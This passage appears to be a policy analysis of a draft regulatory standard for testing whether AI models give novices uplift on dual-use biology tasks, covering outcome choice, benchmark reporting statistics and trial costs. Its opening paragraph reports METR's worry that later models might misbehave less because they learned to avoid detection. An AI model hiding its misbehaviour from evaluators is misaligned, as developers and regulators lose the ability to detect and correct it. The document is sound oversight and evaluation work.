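None of these remedies is complete. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's misbehaviour, but said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks checking for this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. The draft standard should therefore include a request for this access, and treat a pass as provisional if the developer refuses.

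### No agreed outcome

Drug regulators can often choose an outcome that doctors already accept, such as survival, but experts haven't agreed on what counts as meaningful help from an AI model for a novice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that even the word "uplift" has conflicting meanings. RAND, a research organisation, uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions.

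The choice of tasks matters as much as the definition. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied novices who answered questions or completed coding tasks on a computer. Such a study can show whether a model helps people with knowledge and planning, but not whether they can carry out the work in a laboratory.

The test could measure success at one task or at the whole sequence. If AI made people 1.26 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, it would double their chance of completing all three. Partial progress may also matter. In the 2025 trial, more people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, although slightly fewer completed the whole sequence.

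The best available remedy is to make the full sequence the main outcome and set a separate warning level for partial progress. A model that exceeded the warning level would need a larger trial, even if it passed on the main outcome. The regulator should also ask forecasters to predict the result beforehand, as the 2025 team did, to show how surprising it is. A pass would still apply only to novices. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to run, and METR wants researchers to start designing them now.

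### Reporting the tests between trials

Between trials, the regulator would have to rely on benchmarks, and developers often report too little for anyone to interpret them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outputs and attempts. None of the documents described how much the attempts depended on each other.

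This dependence can nearly double the upper bound on the harm rate. Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The prompts are then worth about as much as 274 independent ones. If none produces a harmful answer, the upper bound is roughly 1.1%, compared with 0.57% if all 520 were independent. When an expert adapts each prompt to the last answer, the whole session counts as only one trial.

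Several recent reporting standards would help in writing a minimum standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for example, requires at least a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. In its sample text, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run, which followed a slight change to the prompt. A regulator with a 60% cutoff would need to see both figures, because the cutoff falls between them.

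*Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks for the smallest effect the test could detect and the analyses planned in advance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that reports confidence intervals and enforces a minimum sample size. Better reporting lets a regulator recognise a weak test, but whether the developer has a reason to run a stronger one still depends on who has the burden of proof.

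### Developers who would rather not test

A strict standard may lead developers to test less. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the draft's three groups of 175 would cost about $6.5 million, but METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the actual cost should be lower.

Suppose the safeguards cost a developer $2 million a month in computing and lost customers, and the model has a 57.5% chance of passing (assuming 30% of models double the success rate and the rest have no effect). Testing then saves an average of $1.15 million a month, so it pays only if the result stays valid for almost six months. The developer wouldn't test if every update required a new trial.

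Developers can share the cost. If three models were tested together, using the same internet group and positive control, the cost per model would fall to about $3.6 million. The trial would then pay for itself in a little over three months. If a developer still chose not to test, its model would keep the safeguards, so the public would still be protected, though it would lose some information.

Strict rules could also discourage developers from sharing information. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, and METR values being able to try such arrangements without the friction of formal oversight. But OpenAI had the right to block any conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR says the public shouldn't treat its evaluation as robust formal accountability. A regulator can make developers less afraid to disclose findings by stating in advance which ones lead to more testing,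 and by not penalising a developer just for reporting one.

The cost of reporting is a weaker objection, because Kaur's template mostly covers data that developers already hold. The objection about the cost of testing is strongest for models with published weights. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, so the draft's default offers no protection and the regulator would have to block any release that hadn't passed the trial. A small developer that couldn't afford the trial then couldn't publish even a harmless model, unless governments or larger companies helped pay for the testing.
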